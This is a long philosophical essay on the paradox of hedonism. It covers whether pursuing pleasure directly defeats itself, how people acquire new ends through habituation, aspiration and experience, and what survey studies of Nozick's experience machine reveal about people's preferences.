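In *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating* (2003), Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein tested whether trying to be happy backfires. They played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, asking some to make themselves feel as happy as possible and some to keep track of how happy they were. Both groups tended to end up less happy than people who just listened. The piece is harsh and hard to classify as pleasant or unpleasant, which makes it a good test of whether effort changes the experience. But trying to enjoy such a piece may be unusually likely to fail, and someone who tries to enjoy a comic song might do better.

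Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, tried to change how much people valued happiness. Some participants read a made-up newspaper article about the benefits of happiness, while others read a similar article praising something else. They then watched a happy or a sad film. The women who had read about happiness enjoyed the happy film less than the others did, apparently because they were disappointed with their own reactions. The article made no such difference to the women who watched the sad film. In a separate survey, women who valued happiness more were less happy, but only if their lives were fairly free of stress. Each study had fewer than a hundred participants, all women.

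Later work suggests that wanting to be happy isn't the problem. *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas et al., 2024) uses surveys and daily diaries from 1,815 people to separate two attitudes that earlier questionnaires had combined. Regarding happiness as a very important goal had little connection with well-being. People who worried about whether they were happy enough had lower well-being and tended to feel bad about their own feelings, even during pleasant events. These are correlations, so unhappiness may cause the worrying instead.

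The results fit Mill's warning about self-questioning better than they fit Butler's argument. Helen could regard pleasure as the only thing that matters and still avoid the harm if she didn't keep checking how happy she was. A few minutes of listening to music can't show the effects of years of devotion, so to test the argument about new ends, researchers would have to follow people who took up a vocation in order to be happier and compare them with similar people who kept pursuing pleasure directly.

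### Whether she could bring herself to care

Helen could be convinced that caring about something other than pleasure would make her happier and still not care about it. Mill was in this position during his breakdown. Everyone he admired told him that sympathy with other people was the greatest source of happiness, and he believed them, but knowing that a feeling would make him happy "did not give me the feeling".

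Sidgwick was more hopeful. He agreed that nobody can produce a desire just by willing it, but he pointed out that people usually become interested in whatever they work hard at. They also often forget their original purposes, as when a man who wanted money for what it could buy ends up sacrificing everything to make more of it. If it is so easy to forget an end while pursuing the means, Helen should be able to do it on purpose. Sidgwick thought this could work even for a man who began by caring about nothing except his own pleasure, though he doubted that such a man had ever existed. He concluded that the pursuit of pleasure is "practically self-limiting" but not futile.

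Sidgwick and Mill describe different stages of acquiring a goal. Helen can conclude by reasoning that she should join a laboratory, and her reasoning can keep her there through the dull early months. But reasoning alone won't make her care about the results. That also takes months of work alongside people who care about them, and even then it may not happen.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes what a seeker of pleasure might be like if she succeeded in acquiring other goals. He distinguishes two kinds of hedonism. A subjective hedonist tries, whenever she can, to work out which action will make her happiest and then does it. Objective hedonism is the view that a person should do what will in fact make her happiest, even if that means not thinking about her happiness at all. A *sophisticated hedonist* wants to lead the happiest life she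 can, but is ready to stop calculating whenever calculating would make her less happy.

A seeker of pleasure might look for people who resemble her and are very happy. If she notices that they are loyal to their friends, she has to ask how to become a loyal friend, because seeming loyal isn't what makes them happy. Railton compares her to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. His coach tells him to think less about his performance and more about the play itself, and he comes to love the game for its own sake. He also wins more often. He would have given up the coach's approach if he hadn't, and he doesn't need to hide this from himself.

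The sophisticated hedonist meets what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. She often acts for the sake of her friends rather than for her own happiness, but she would not act this way if it kept her from leading her happiest life.

Railton argues that she can really care about her friends even if she would drop them once they stopped bringing her pleasure. To deny this, he says, is to confuse how strong a commitment is with what it is a commitment to. A man can love both his wife and his child for their own sakes, even though he could put only one of them first if both needed him at once. Most friendships would also end under some conditions, and we don't call them all fake.

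Conditional love still seems to be love, but the particular condition may matter. A friend who learns that Helen will stay loyal only as long as it makes Helen happy might well trust her less, and both would then enjoy the friendship less. Railton acknowledges in a note that commitments that depend on one's own happiness may not be the kind found in the happiest lives.

Helen also has to decide how often to review her friendships. If she does it every week, she is monitoring her happiness again, but if she never does it, she won't notice when they stop making her happy. Railton's sensible hedonist reconsiders a commitment when things are clearly going wrong, but not every time something else looks slightly better. That seems workable, although it means she will sometimes stay loyal for longer than is best for her happiness.

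Railton goes further and suggests that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life if it contained more of something else they valued. If so, Helen has a hedonist's reason to stop believing in hedonism altogether. Sidgwick didn't think self-love could abolish itself in this way. He admitted that a rational egoist therefore misses the special joy of complete self-sacrifice, but he thought this joy too rare to count for much.

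Even a hedonist who changed her beliefs would not have refuted hedonism. As Railton points out, she would have changed them *because* it made her happier, and maximum happiness could still be the standard by which to judge her life. (He rejects that standard himself, partly because of the experience machine, and thinks that knowledge, friendship and several other things are valuable too.)

### An end of acquiring ends

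Few people adopt a vocation to increase their pleasure, as Helen does, but Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that the structure of her case is common and doesn't require hedonism. His example is Kate, a teenager who badly wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides to become a surgeon, and eventually pursues surgery for its own sake.

Kate began with the end of settling on a career. Schmidtz calls this a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. His argument runs roughly as follows:

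1. It is instrumentally rational to take effective means to an end one has.
2. Some people have the end of acquiring final ends, such as a career or a person to love.
3. Coming to pursue something for its own sake can be an effective means to that end.
4. So it can be instrumentally rational to choose a final end.

Schmidtz argues that a person can choose a final end as a means without contradiction, because choosing an end is different from pursuing it. He knew when he was starting out that good things happen to people who love to write, and this may have led him to do the things that made him love it. But he doesn't expect to stop wanting to write when he retires. Kate likewise stops looking for a career once she has one, so she can't be practising surgery in order to find one.

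However, the wider end of finding things to live for may persist, and a critic could say that Kate still pursues everything for its sake. Schmidtz asks us to imagine that her husband dies. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she should now look for a replacement as if she had never met him. She can't, because she had come to love him in particular. This is a good reply. It shows that an end acquired for a further purpose can outlast its usefulness for that purpose.

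Schmidtz also rejects the instrumentalists' regress argument, on which a person's reasons must stop at an end she simply has. He thinks her ends can give her reasons for each other. Having things to live for strengthens her will to survive, and surviving lets her pursue those things. Her desire to survive began as a biological instinct, but she now has a reason for it. He adds that a desire for happiness could be the starting point just as well, because people become happy by achieving things they independently care about. He thinks a student who says she wants only to be happy needs to find something to live for.

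But he claims only that final ends can be rational *as choices*, not that surgery is worth more than pleasure in itself. He judges a prospective end by how much it would give a person to live for, which depends on whether pursuing it makes her feel that she is doing something important. It also helps if she is good at it and finds it difficult enough. Model ship builders, for instance, would see no point in a ship that took only a moment to assemble. A worthless project could pass this test if it absorbed someone enough, so passing doesn't guarantee meaning in Wolf's sense.

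Schmidtz does use them to criticise one kind of pleasure-seeking. Bob regards being high on drugs as good in itself. Schmidtz thinks Bob still has reason not to make it his goal, because it would leave him less able to pursue anything else, less inclined to care, and too unreliable for anyone to depend on. Greg Stock's pill need not have these effects. If it doesn't harm the scientist's abilities or friendships, most of the case against Bob's drug doesn't apply to it.

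### When the pill pays better

Suppose Helen gets 5 units of pleasure a day by seeking it directly, but would get 7 if she became devoted to a craft such as pottery. These invented figures illustrate the paradox of hedonism.

Learning to care about pottery takes time. Say that for the first year she gets only 3 units of pleasure a day, 2 fewer than she would have had otherwise. After that she gets 2 more a day than she would have had, so she breaks even at the end of the second year. If she expects to live much longer than that, she has a good instrumental reason to start.

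Now Stock offers her a reliable pill that gives 10 units a day, with no hangover and no loss of effect over time. By the same reasoning, she should take it. Pottery was better than seeking pleasure directly only because the direct methods available to her were poor, and the pill is a direct method that works. Sidgwick had noticed that the paradox barely affects passive pleasures, and the pleasure from a pill is about as passive as a pleasure can be. Butler might object that nobody can feel the joy of discovery without wanting to discover something. But the pill could produce the desire along with the joy, and Helen wouldn't mind that she hadn't discovered anything.

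But by the time the pill arrives, Helen may have come to love pottery as Kate loves surgery. She might then turn the pill down, and this could be perfectly rational given her new ends, though she would still be 3 units a day worse off by her original standard. A pleasure-seeker who foresees this has a reason not to become too devoted to another goal.

Suppose a seeker of pleasure can choose between full devotion to a goal and a looser attachment like that of Railton's hedonist. Full devotion gives her 7 units of pleasure and would lead her to refuse any pill. The looser attachment gives her 6, and she would drop it for something better.

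| | Daily pleasure if no pill arrives | Daily pleasure if the pill arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking pleasure directly | 5 | 10 |
| Loose attachment to the craft | 6 | 10 |
| Full devotion to the craft | 7 | 7 |

If the chance of a pill is *p*, and it would arrive soon after she chose, the loose attachment gives her an average of 6 + 4*p*. Full devotion gives 7 whether or not the pill arrives, so the loose attachment is better when *p* is greater than 1/4. Someone in Butler's day, with no prospect of such a pill, would have done best to devote herself fully to the craft, but someone who believed Stock's prediction should have made sure that she could still give it up.

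## The view that the preference for meaning has to be learned

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warned that only people brought up with good habits could follow his lectures on what is noble and just. Students had to already know that certain actions were good, and he could then explain why. He applied the poet Hesiod's phrase "a useless man" to anyone who did not know this and would not learn it from others.

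If Aristotle is right, Helen's friends cannot argue her into caring about anything besides pleasure. She would first have to learn to care, through training or experience, and only then could reasoning show her whether she was right to care.

### Learning what to enjoy

Myles Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains how an upbringing could give a child knowledge as well as good manners. Suppose a father tells his daughter that it is just to share her toys. She may believe him, but only on trust. He also makes her share repeatedly, and eventually she enjoys it. She then knows for herself that sharing is just, which Aristotle called having "the that", but she doesn't yet have "the because", an understanding of why it is just.

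According to Burnyeat, the girl can learn the truth about sharing by learning to enjoy it, but she has to enjoy it in the right way. Aristotle thought that virtuous people do just things because those things are just, and enjoy them for that reason. If the girl shares happily only because her father praises her, she has learned to like praise, but if she enjoys the fairness of sharing, she already sees something good in fairness. Aristotle therefore listed habituation as a source of starting points alongside perception, by which we learn that fire is hot, and induction, by which we learn that everyone breathes.

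People with good habits still need to reason. A girl who shares out of habit may not know what to do when two friends both have a claim on the same toy, and Aristotle didn't think that rules could settle every case. As Burnyeat reads him, he was lecturing to people who already wanted and enjoyed virtuous action. He hoped to help them understand what to do and why, and thought that this understanding would give them a further motive to do it. He did not expect a lecture to create a motive for virtue in someone who had none.

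Aristotle thought that people of fully good character find nothing as pleasant as good action, so he would not have described the choice about Stock's pill as one between pleasure and something better. Stock can answer that his pill is more pleasant by design. An Aristotelian might then say that the scientist's pleasure is pleasure *in having found something out*, so the pill would have to deceive her to produce it. She would need some reason to mind being deceived, and on this view that reason has to come from her upbringing.

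### The child who plays chess for sweets

In Burnyeat's account, the learner does the right things under guidance until she enjoys them, but he leaves open what motivates her to start. *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* argues that she need not begin with virtuous motives, because practising virtuous actions can itself lead her to discover something and change her motives. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes a similar change in a learner who is at first motivated by a bribe.

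A very bright seven-year-old girl has no particular wish to learn chess, but she badly wants sweets. An adult offers her 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth whenever she wins. He promises to play so that winning will be difficult but possible.

At first the child reasons only about how to get sweets. Playing gets her some and winning gets her more, so she plays to win. Cheating would work just as well, and MacIntyre points out that she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it.

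To win honestly, she has to think about chess. She might work out that moving a pawn would expose her queen. This is reasoning too, but it is about how to win, not whether chess is worth playing.

Then, MacIntyre hopes, she begins to care about what only chess or a game very like it can offer: a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. She now wants to play well by the standards of the game. MacIntyre doesn't say that she infers this from anything, and it is hard to see what the premises would be. It doesn't follow from her wanting sweets or from any fact about how the pieces move. She seems instead to notice something good about the game once she has played enough to see it.

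Once she cares, she can conclude that if she cheats, she will be defeating herself, not the adult. That conclusion follows easily from her new goal, but she could not have reached it in the first week.

MacIntyre calls sweets, money and status external goods, because people can always get them some other way. Internal goods are those that people can get only by taking part in a practice. *Missing the point?* (2026) gives his example of portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and the kind of life a painter leads. MacIntyre adds that people who lack experience of a practice are not competent to judge its internal goods. If so, the child who had never played chess could not judge whether it was worth more than sweets, and Helen may be unable to judge whether discovery is worth more than the joy of it.

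The chess example is a convincing account of how someone could acquire an end without deducing it, but it is less convincing as evidence that the new end is something other than pleasure. Competitive intensity is at least partly a feeling, and a child who had come to play only for that feeling would have no reason to refuse a pill that supplied it. A child who wanted to be good at chess would, because the pill wouldn't improve her play.

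### Choosing a value before one can see it

An adult decided for the seven-year-old that learning to love chess was worth the trouble. Adults have to make such decisions for themselves, and the philosopher L. A. Paul thinks this is a problem for them.

Paul is interested in transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences that teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and that also change her core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both.

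In her 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, of a modern kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. But you have no idea what it is like, and they may love it only because it has changed them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she argues that deciding whether to become a parent raises a similar problem. If you base the decision on what you think having a child would be like for you, it is not rational, whether or not you choose to have one.

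Helen would face the same problem if a year in a laboratory would give her Sam's preferences. By her present scores, which count only pleasure, she should stay away, but by her later scores, which would also count achievement, she should be glad she went. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that any verdict on such a choice would arbitrarily favour one set of preferences.

The pill could be transformative too. If it changed what the scientist cared about, she would probably be as enthusiastic afterwards as the vampires are. So Paul's problem doesn't support Yudkowsky's position, because no one can fully assess either a life of discovery or life on the pill without having experienced some of it.

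In reply, *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences usually resemble familiar ones closely enough to give us partial knowledge of them, and that this is often enough for a rational estimate of how desirable they would be. Helen may have solved a crossword, for example, which would give her some idea of what it is like to find something out. This is a good answer to the part of the problem that comes from ignorance, but Helen could know exactly what the laboratory would be like and still not know which set of scores to use.

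Paul suggests that a person could choose rationally by acting on a preference for having new preferences. Agnes Callard objects that this preference would be as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child. It would also be a reason for Helen to take the pill, if the pill would give her new preferences.

Callard thinks the problem looks worse than it is because philosophers concentrate on a single moment of choice. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, that people do not decide to become parents blindly. They imagine being parents and spend time with other people's children, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" comes in the middle of a longer change.

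In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard describes two changes in her own life. As a vegetarian visiting her extended family in Hungary, she kept refusing the food they cooked for her. She decided this made her a bad guest, so she started eating meat and tried to enjoy it. She calls this self-cultivation, because she already valued hospitality and was working out what it required.

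The other change began when she entered a doctoral programme in classics. She could see something good in a classicist's life, but if anyone had asked her what, she would have said something vague about fulfilment. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. The value of what she was doing slowly became clearer to her. She calls this aspiration. None of her earlier values had told her to do it, and she was working to appreciate something that she could not yet properly see. (She eventually moved to philosophy.)

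*Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) quotes passages in which Callard compares two students in a music class who both want a good grade. One would be content to get the grade without learning to appreciate music, but the other wouldn't, even though she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard says that the second student, an aspirant, acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet grasp. It combines something that appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate, with the love of music that would move the person she is trying to become. She knows that any reason she could state today would be incomplete.

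This is different from being convinced or conditioned. If an argument had convinced the student, she could say what is good about music in terms of things she already valued, and the class would be a way to get it. If someone had conditioned her by feeding her chocolate during symphonies until she liked them, the change would have happened to her. Callard, following Joseph Raz, holds that a change is a person's own work if she makes it because she takes herself to see a reason for it. The second student changes in this way. She is critical of her own progress, and she asks her teachers for help because she suspects she is missing something.

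MacIntyre's child is at first taught chess in a way much closer to conditioning, since the adult knows what chess has to offer and the child doesn't. Callard thinks this is an appropriate way to teach small children but a disrespectful way to treat university students. She also rejects comparing students to customers, because a good customer knows what she wants before entering the shop, while students go to university partly to find out what to want.

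Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge, so he made himself run. It got easier, he began to enjoy pushing through the pain, and after a while he loved running itself. He thinks he had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and that they changed and multiplied. The music student also has ordinary reasons, since music seems valuable to her and people she respects love it.

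He is probably right about this. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, argues that her aspirants respect their pursuits only intellectually and have no desire to engage in them. Katsafanas's runner is more believable because he wants several things from the start. But Katsafanas still had to run for a long time before he loved running. Even if we drop proleptic reasons from the account, he could not have come to love running just by thinking about it.

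Callard's account also fills a gap in Schmidtz's story of Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life and settles on surgery. Callard asks how Kate got from wanting a career to wanting that one. If Kate picked surgery at random, she didn't reason her way to it, and if it served desires she already had, she chose it as a means. Callard suggests that Kate gradually came to see what was good about surgery, which would make her choice rational without making surgery merely a means.

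Helen is harder to help because, unlike Kate and the music student, she doesn't suspect, as described so far, that she is missing something. She might join a laboratory for pleasure and come to care about the results, as Sidgwick's bored man did, but she would not be aspiring to anything when she joined.

### Pleasure as evidence

An adult's bribes helped the child learn, and professors helped Callard. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), Elijah Millgram argues that people can also find out for themselves what is worth wanting, by a kind of induction from experience.

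His main example is Michelle, who looks after indoor plants for offices. She once found a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves. Replacing it would have been expensive, so she pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, which thrilled her. She learned that she liked bringing trees back to life, and then, more generally, that she liked the challenge of reviving living things through her own skill and persistence. She decided that her next job would involve treating and nurturing them. She had set out to save her employer money, and in doing so she acquired a new end that nobody had tried to teach her.

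Millgram compares this to learning from observation. If I open the refrigerator and see milk, I believe that there is milk in it, and I haven't inferred this from another belief. He thinks that pleasure plays the same role in decisions about what to do:

1. To desire something is to be committed to its being desirable, much as believing something commits a person to its being true.
2. Taking pleasure in something is judging from experience, without inference, that it is desirable.
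3. A person can generalise from such judgements, as she can from observations.
4. So she can reason her way from experience to a new end.

Displeasure can be evidence too. Pat, a dancer who supported herself by waitressing, kept losing jobs and cried all the time. Eventually she took her misery as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing. Millgram reports that she quit waitressing because it was wrong for her, and that she distinguished this from quitting to stop feeling bad.

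If pleasure is evidence of value, hedonists are making a mistake. Millgram thinks that people who pursue pleasure for itself are collecting evidence without caring what it is evidence of. They are like someone who investigates a question only to feel sure of the answer. Investigating a question usually does make people surer, but feeling sure isn't normally their aim. If it were, they could listen to anyone persuasive without caring whether that person was honest.

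Stock's pill would then be like a forged document. The scientist would feel that her work was worthwhile when there was no work. Millgram predicts that the pill would fail even as a source of pleasure, because pleasures start to seem hollow once we realise they don't respond to anything desirable, and hollow pleasures soon stop being pleasures. That may be true of flattery, but he also mentions drug addicts as people whose pleasure doesn't match what is desirable, and they can know this and still enjoy the drug.

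Millgram's treatment of chocolate cake gives a hedonist a better reply. Millgram says that a man who wants cake wants the *sensations* of eating it, and that these are what he finds desirable. It would be strange to say that he wants the cake so that he can judge it to be desirable. But a pill can also provide sensations. If Stock wants certain sensations from science, and finds them as desirable as the man finds the taste of cake, then the pill would give him what he wants and his pleasure in it would not be misleading.

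Sinhababu and Millgram both treat enjoyment as evidence of value, but they disagree about what is valuable. Sinhababu thinks Michelle's thrill shows that the thrill itself is good, while Millgram thinks it is fallible evidence that reviving trees is good. Michelle said she wanted to tend trees, which is closer to Millgram's reading. But her description shows what she came to want, and doesn't settle whether she was right that trees are worth the trouble.

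An instrumentalist may deny that she reasoned her way to a new end. He can say that she wanted enjoyment all along, predicted from experience that she would enjoy tending trees, and tended them as a means to that enjoyment. In *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of the book in which Millgram developed his view, Buckareff illustrates this objection with a drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness, predicts that he will enjoy another, and goes to the pub.

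Millgram replies that prediction is useful only if the person already has a desire that matches what she predicts. People keep facing situations they have never thought about, and he doesn't think anyone has desires general enough to cover all of them. Buckareff isn't sure this answer is adequate. A desire for enjoyment does seem general enough, because people can enjoy almost anything. So Millgram has to rely on his other argument, that Michelle wasn't trying to get pleasure, which is plausible for her but less so for the drinker.

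Induction from pleasure also may not lead everyone to the same ends. Millgram accepts that people enjoy different things, and thinks this is largely because different things are desirable for different people. Michelle can therefore learn that she should work with plants without learning anything about what Pat should do. By the same method, Yudkowsky might learn that discovery is desirable for him, and Stock that it isn't for Stock, without either being mistaken.

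### What else an upbringing can teach

Parents can teach children to enjoy many things besides fairness and chess. Hedonists might teach their son to distrust ambition and savour hot baths. Zealots might teach their daughter that only their sect's mission matters. Aesthetes might teach their son that only beauty is worth living for, and that other people's hunger matters little. Each child does as the parents say, comes to enjoy it, and feels that the parents were right.

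These families have everything that made upbringing look like a source of knowledge. Burnyeat writes that a well-raised child will "discover that what you have been told is true", but the zealots' daughter would describe her experience the same way. MacIntyre says that people without experience of a practice cannot judge its internal goods, and her parents say this about anyone who criticises the sect. She may even be an aspirant in Callard's sense, with mentors she admires and a painful awareness that she doesn't yet grasp what they grasp. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants always have models to learn from, and a sect has many such models.

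None of the philosophers claims that every upbringing is good. Aristotle required *good* habits, and said in the second book of the *Ethics* that the habits we form when young make "all the difference". Callard says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people kinder and others more callous. These qualifications are reasonable, but they mean that the theory of how people learn values doesn't show which values are worth learning.

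We could try to separate the families by asking which educated their children and which indoctrinated them. Philosophers of education have looked for the difference in what teachers teach, how they teach it, what they are trying to achieve, and how the teaching affects the pupil.

If we distinguish education from indoctrination by content, education passes on what is true or worthwhile, and indoctrination passes on something else. This test presupposes the values in dispute. To apply it to the hedonists' son, we would already have to know whether anything is better than pleasure.

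A test of method would require teachers to give reasons and not use rewards or pressure. But MacIntyre's adult uses sweets, and Burnyeat's father makes his daughter share. Harry Brighouse, whom Callard quotes, points out that schools force children to sit still for seven hours a day among "other coerced detainees". If reward and compulsion amount to indoctrination, almost every childhood includes a great deal of it. Raz's criterion is less strict, since it requires only that a person change because of what she takes to be reasons. But the zealots' daughter meets it, because she takes the sect's mission to be an excellent reason. We could insist that her reasons be good ones, but then we would be testing content again.

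A more promising test is what the teacher is trying to achieve. Callard's best teacher would listen to her intently and then say, "Another sentence," because the teacher wanted her to find out what she herself thought. Callard also says that at a good university, students can study almost anything, nobody expects them to be experts yet, and professors will guide them in a subject only if they choose to devote themselves to it. A sect that offers one way of life and punishes doubt fails this test.

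The last test is whether the pupil ends up able to hear objections, learn how other people live and change her mind. It does not require her to have started from reasons. The chess player passes if she can later ask whether chess deserves so much of her time, even though she began playing for sweets.

The tests of aim and result presuppose that it is good for people to think for themselves, but not that discovery is better than pleasure. The zealots would reject this presupposition and say that doubt is a danger parents should protect a child from. A hedonist might accept it only as a useful rule, because on his view a closed mind would be better for someone who was happier with one. So the tests are not neutral among all views, although Yudkowsky and Stock could probably both accept them.

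If they did, it would not settle their disagreement. The hedonists may have brought up their son very well by this standard. They may have given him Plato and Nozick to read, answered all his questions and sent him to a good university, where he considered a career in science before returning to a life of pleasure. The tests give us a reason to discount the confidence of the zealots' daughter, but not his.

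Aristotle would add that a grown-up pupil can look for "the because", the reason behind what she was taught. This is a real test, because she might not find one. A woman whose parents taught her to despise foreigners may look for a reason and find only the habit. But a pupil who judges whether a reason is good enough relies on other things she learned in the same way. For example, the scientist may decide that discovery matters because it is better to understand the world than to be mistaken about it, but the hedonists' son will ask what is so good about understanding.

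Children from rival schools agree about the multiplication table because any of them can check it by counting. A chess player who thinks she is good can likewise find out by losing that she plays badly. But she can't find out from the result of any game whether chess was worth learning to love.

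## What experience machine studies show about people's preferences

Nozick's experience machine argument depends partly on the claim that most people would refuse to plug in, and that they would refuse because they care about reality. Experimenters have been testing that claim since about 2010, though a survey can't show whether a real discovery is worth more than the joy of making one.

### Asking Nozick's question

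In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) gave first-year philosophy and marketing students Nozick's 1974 version of the thought experiment. Of the 79 who answered, 66 preferred reality and 13 (16%) would plug in. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

Weijers also asked participants for their reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused had ignored some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might not work. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers thought a further 10% had overactive imaginations, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair, since one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing the machine is that it is artificial.

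These students might still have refused to plug in if they had followed the instructions. Someone who gives a bad reason for refusing may also have a better one, and Weijers acknowledges that people's stated reasons may not be what moved them. Even if we exclude a third of the refusals and keep every acceptance, about 44 of the remaining 57 students refused.

### Preferring the life one already has

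People who refuse Nozick's machine may just dislike change, since refusing lets them keep the lives they have. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are *status quo bias*. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two studies of it. In one, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar as a reward, chosen at random, and then let them swap freely. Because the rewards were random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did. In the other, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Roughly 60% of those with an expensive, reliable supply preferred to keep it, as did roughly 60% of those with a cheap, unreliable one, and only 6% of each group preferred the other group's supply.

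Weijers thinks this bias best explains why people refuse the machine. But a preference for one's own life isn't always a bias. A woman knows what her life is like but has only Nozick's word for the machine, and she may love people she would leave behind, reasons that don't apply to keeping a mug.

In his 2010 paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard makes life in the machine, rather than real life, the familiar one. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes the story that De Brigard gave to students. In it, a Mr Smith comes to your door and explains that someone has plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that all your experiences so far have come from a program designed to give you pleasure. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

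The participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 in each of the three original groups. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, one group was told nothing about their real lives, another was told they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and the third was told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In a follow-up that Ross describes, some students read only that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far".

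| What students learned about their real life | Stayed in the machine | Returned to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are in prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are rich artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life they have known | 59% | 41% |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% and doesn't mention the prison, which makes it sound as if hardly anyone wanted to go back.)

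The prison result is the least informative, because a person could care a lot about reality and still not want to live in a cell. The Monaco result is more surprising because half the students chose to stay in the machine. A hedonist should leave if she expects to have a better time in Monaco, and someone who values reality has a further reason to leave. The students who stayed were probably attached to the life they knew, unless they didn't believe Mr Smith.

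That attachment can't explain the choices of the group who learned nothing about their real lives. They had a familiar life that someone had designed to be pleasant, and 54% of them gave it up for an unknown life whose only advertised advantage was that it was real. Some may have left out of curiosity, and others because they felt they had no right to stay, since Mr Smith says that the machine was meant for someone else. But they appear to have cared about reality, although philosophers usually cite this study as evidence that people don't.

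The groups were also very small. The 54% represents 13 students, and the 50% represents 12. When 12 out of 24 people choose to stay, the share of the wider population who would make that choice could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

### Why reversing the case does not remove the bias

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the machine is the status quo in De Brigard's story, so someone who dislikes change will want to stay in it, just as she would want to stay out of Nozick's. Comparing the two cases can show that people favour whatever they already have, but it can't show what they would choose without that bias.

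The cases differ in other ways too. Nozick's machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, while De Brigard's continues the life you have already had. Leaving De Brigard's machine also means losing everyone you thought you knew. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011 and tested his own versions of the scenario on a broader sample from two countries. When he stressed that people would have to start a new life in reality, 71% chose to stay in the machine. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships probably makes status quo bias look stronger than it is, though he thinks some of the effect would remain without that loss.

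Weijers tried to avoid this problem by using a case in which neither life is the status quo. A stranger called Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris now has to choose one or the other for the rest of his life. He will live equally long either way, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

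About 55% chose the machine. (Rowland reports 82 respondents, but Weijers's own notes suggest 77, which fits better because 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.) With so few respondents, 55% isn't clear evidence that most people would choose the machine. Weijers concludes only that the case isn't strong evidence for or against theories on which nothing but experience matters to well-being.

Weijers changed Nozick's story in three steps, testing a separate group at each one. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) gives the size of each effect. Removing distractions from the story raised the share choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of the respondent added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12.

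So only the last of these steps changes what the status quo is. The step from oneself to a stranger is supposed to help because people think more rationally about choices that don't affect them. But they also know less about strangers. Someone might give a friend a difficult novel but give a stranger chocolates, because nearly everyone likes chocolate. Respondents don't know what Boris hopes to do with his life, so recommending extra pleasure may just seem safer.

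### From a machine to a pill

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with an experience pill, and the share of people favouring pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People are used to taking pills, which may explain some of the difference. But the pill also changes the choice, according to the same source, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and deals with real people. She gives up having feelings that suit her situation.

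The difference matters for Greg Stock's pill. If a scientist could take it and still know that she had discovered nothing, it would resemble Hindriks and Douven's pill, and about half of people might be willing to take it. If it worked only by convincing her that she had made a discovery, it would be more like a small experience machine, and fewer people would probably want it.

### Whether philosophers answer better

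Guido Löhr (2018) found little difference between philosophers and laypeople in how well they answered the question Nozick asked, even though philosophers have more practice with imaginary cases. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople either ignored part of the story or added something to it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although the question was about what would be best for the person choosing. The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers about different versions of the machine, and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople.

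In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. About 77% said no or leaned towards no, and about 13% said yes or leaned towards yes. Weijers's first-year students answered in much the same way, but the philosophers' answers add little further evidence. Introductory ethics books had presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism for decades, so philosophers knew which answer their colleagues expected.

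### When neither life is happier

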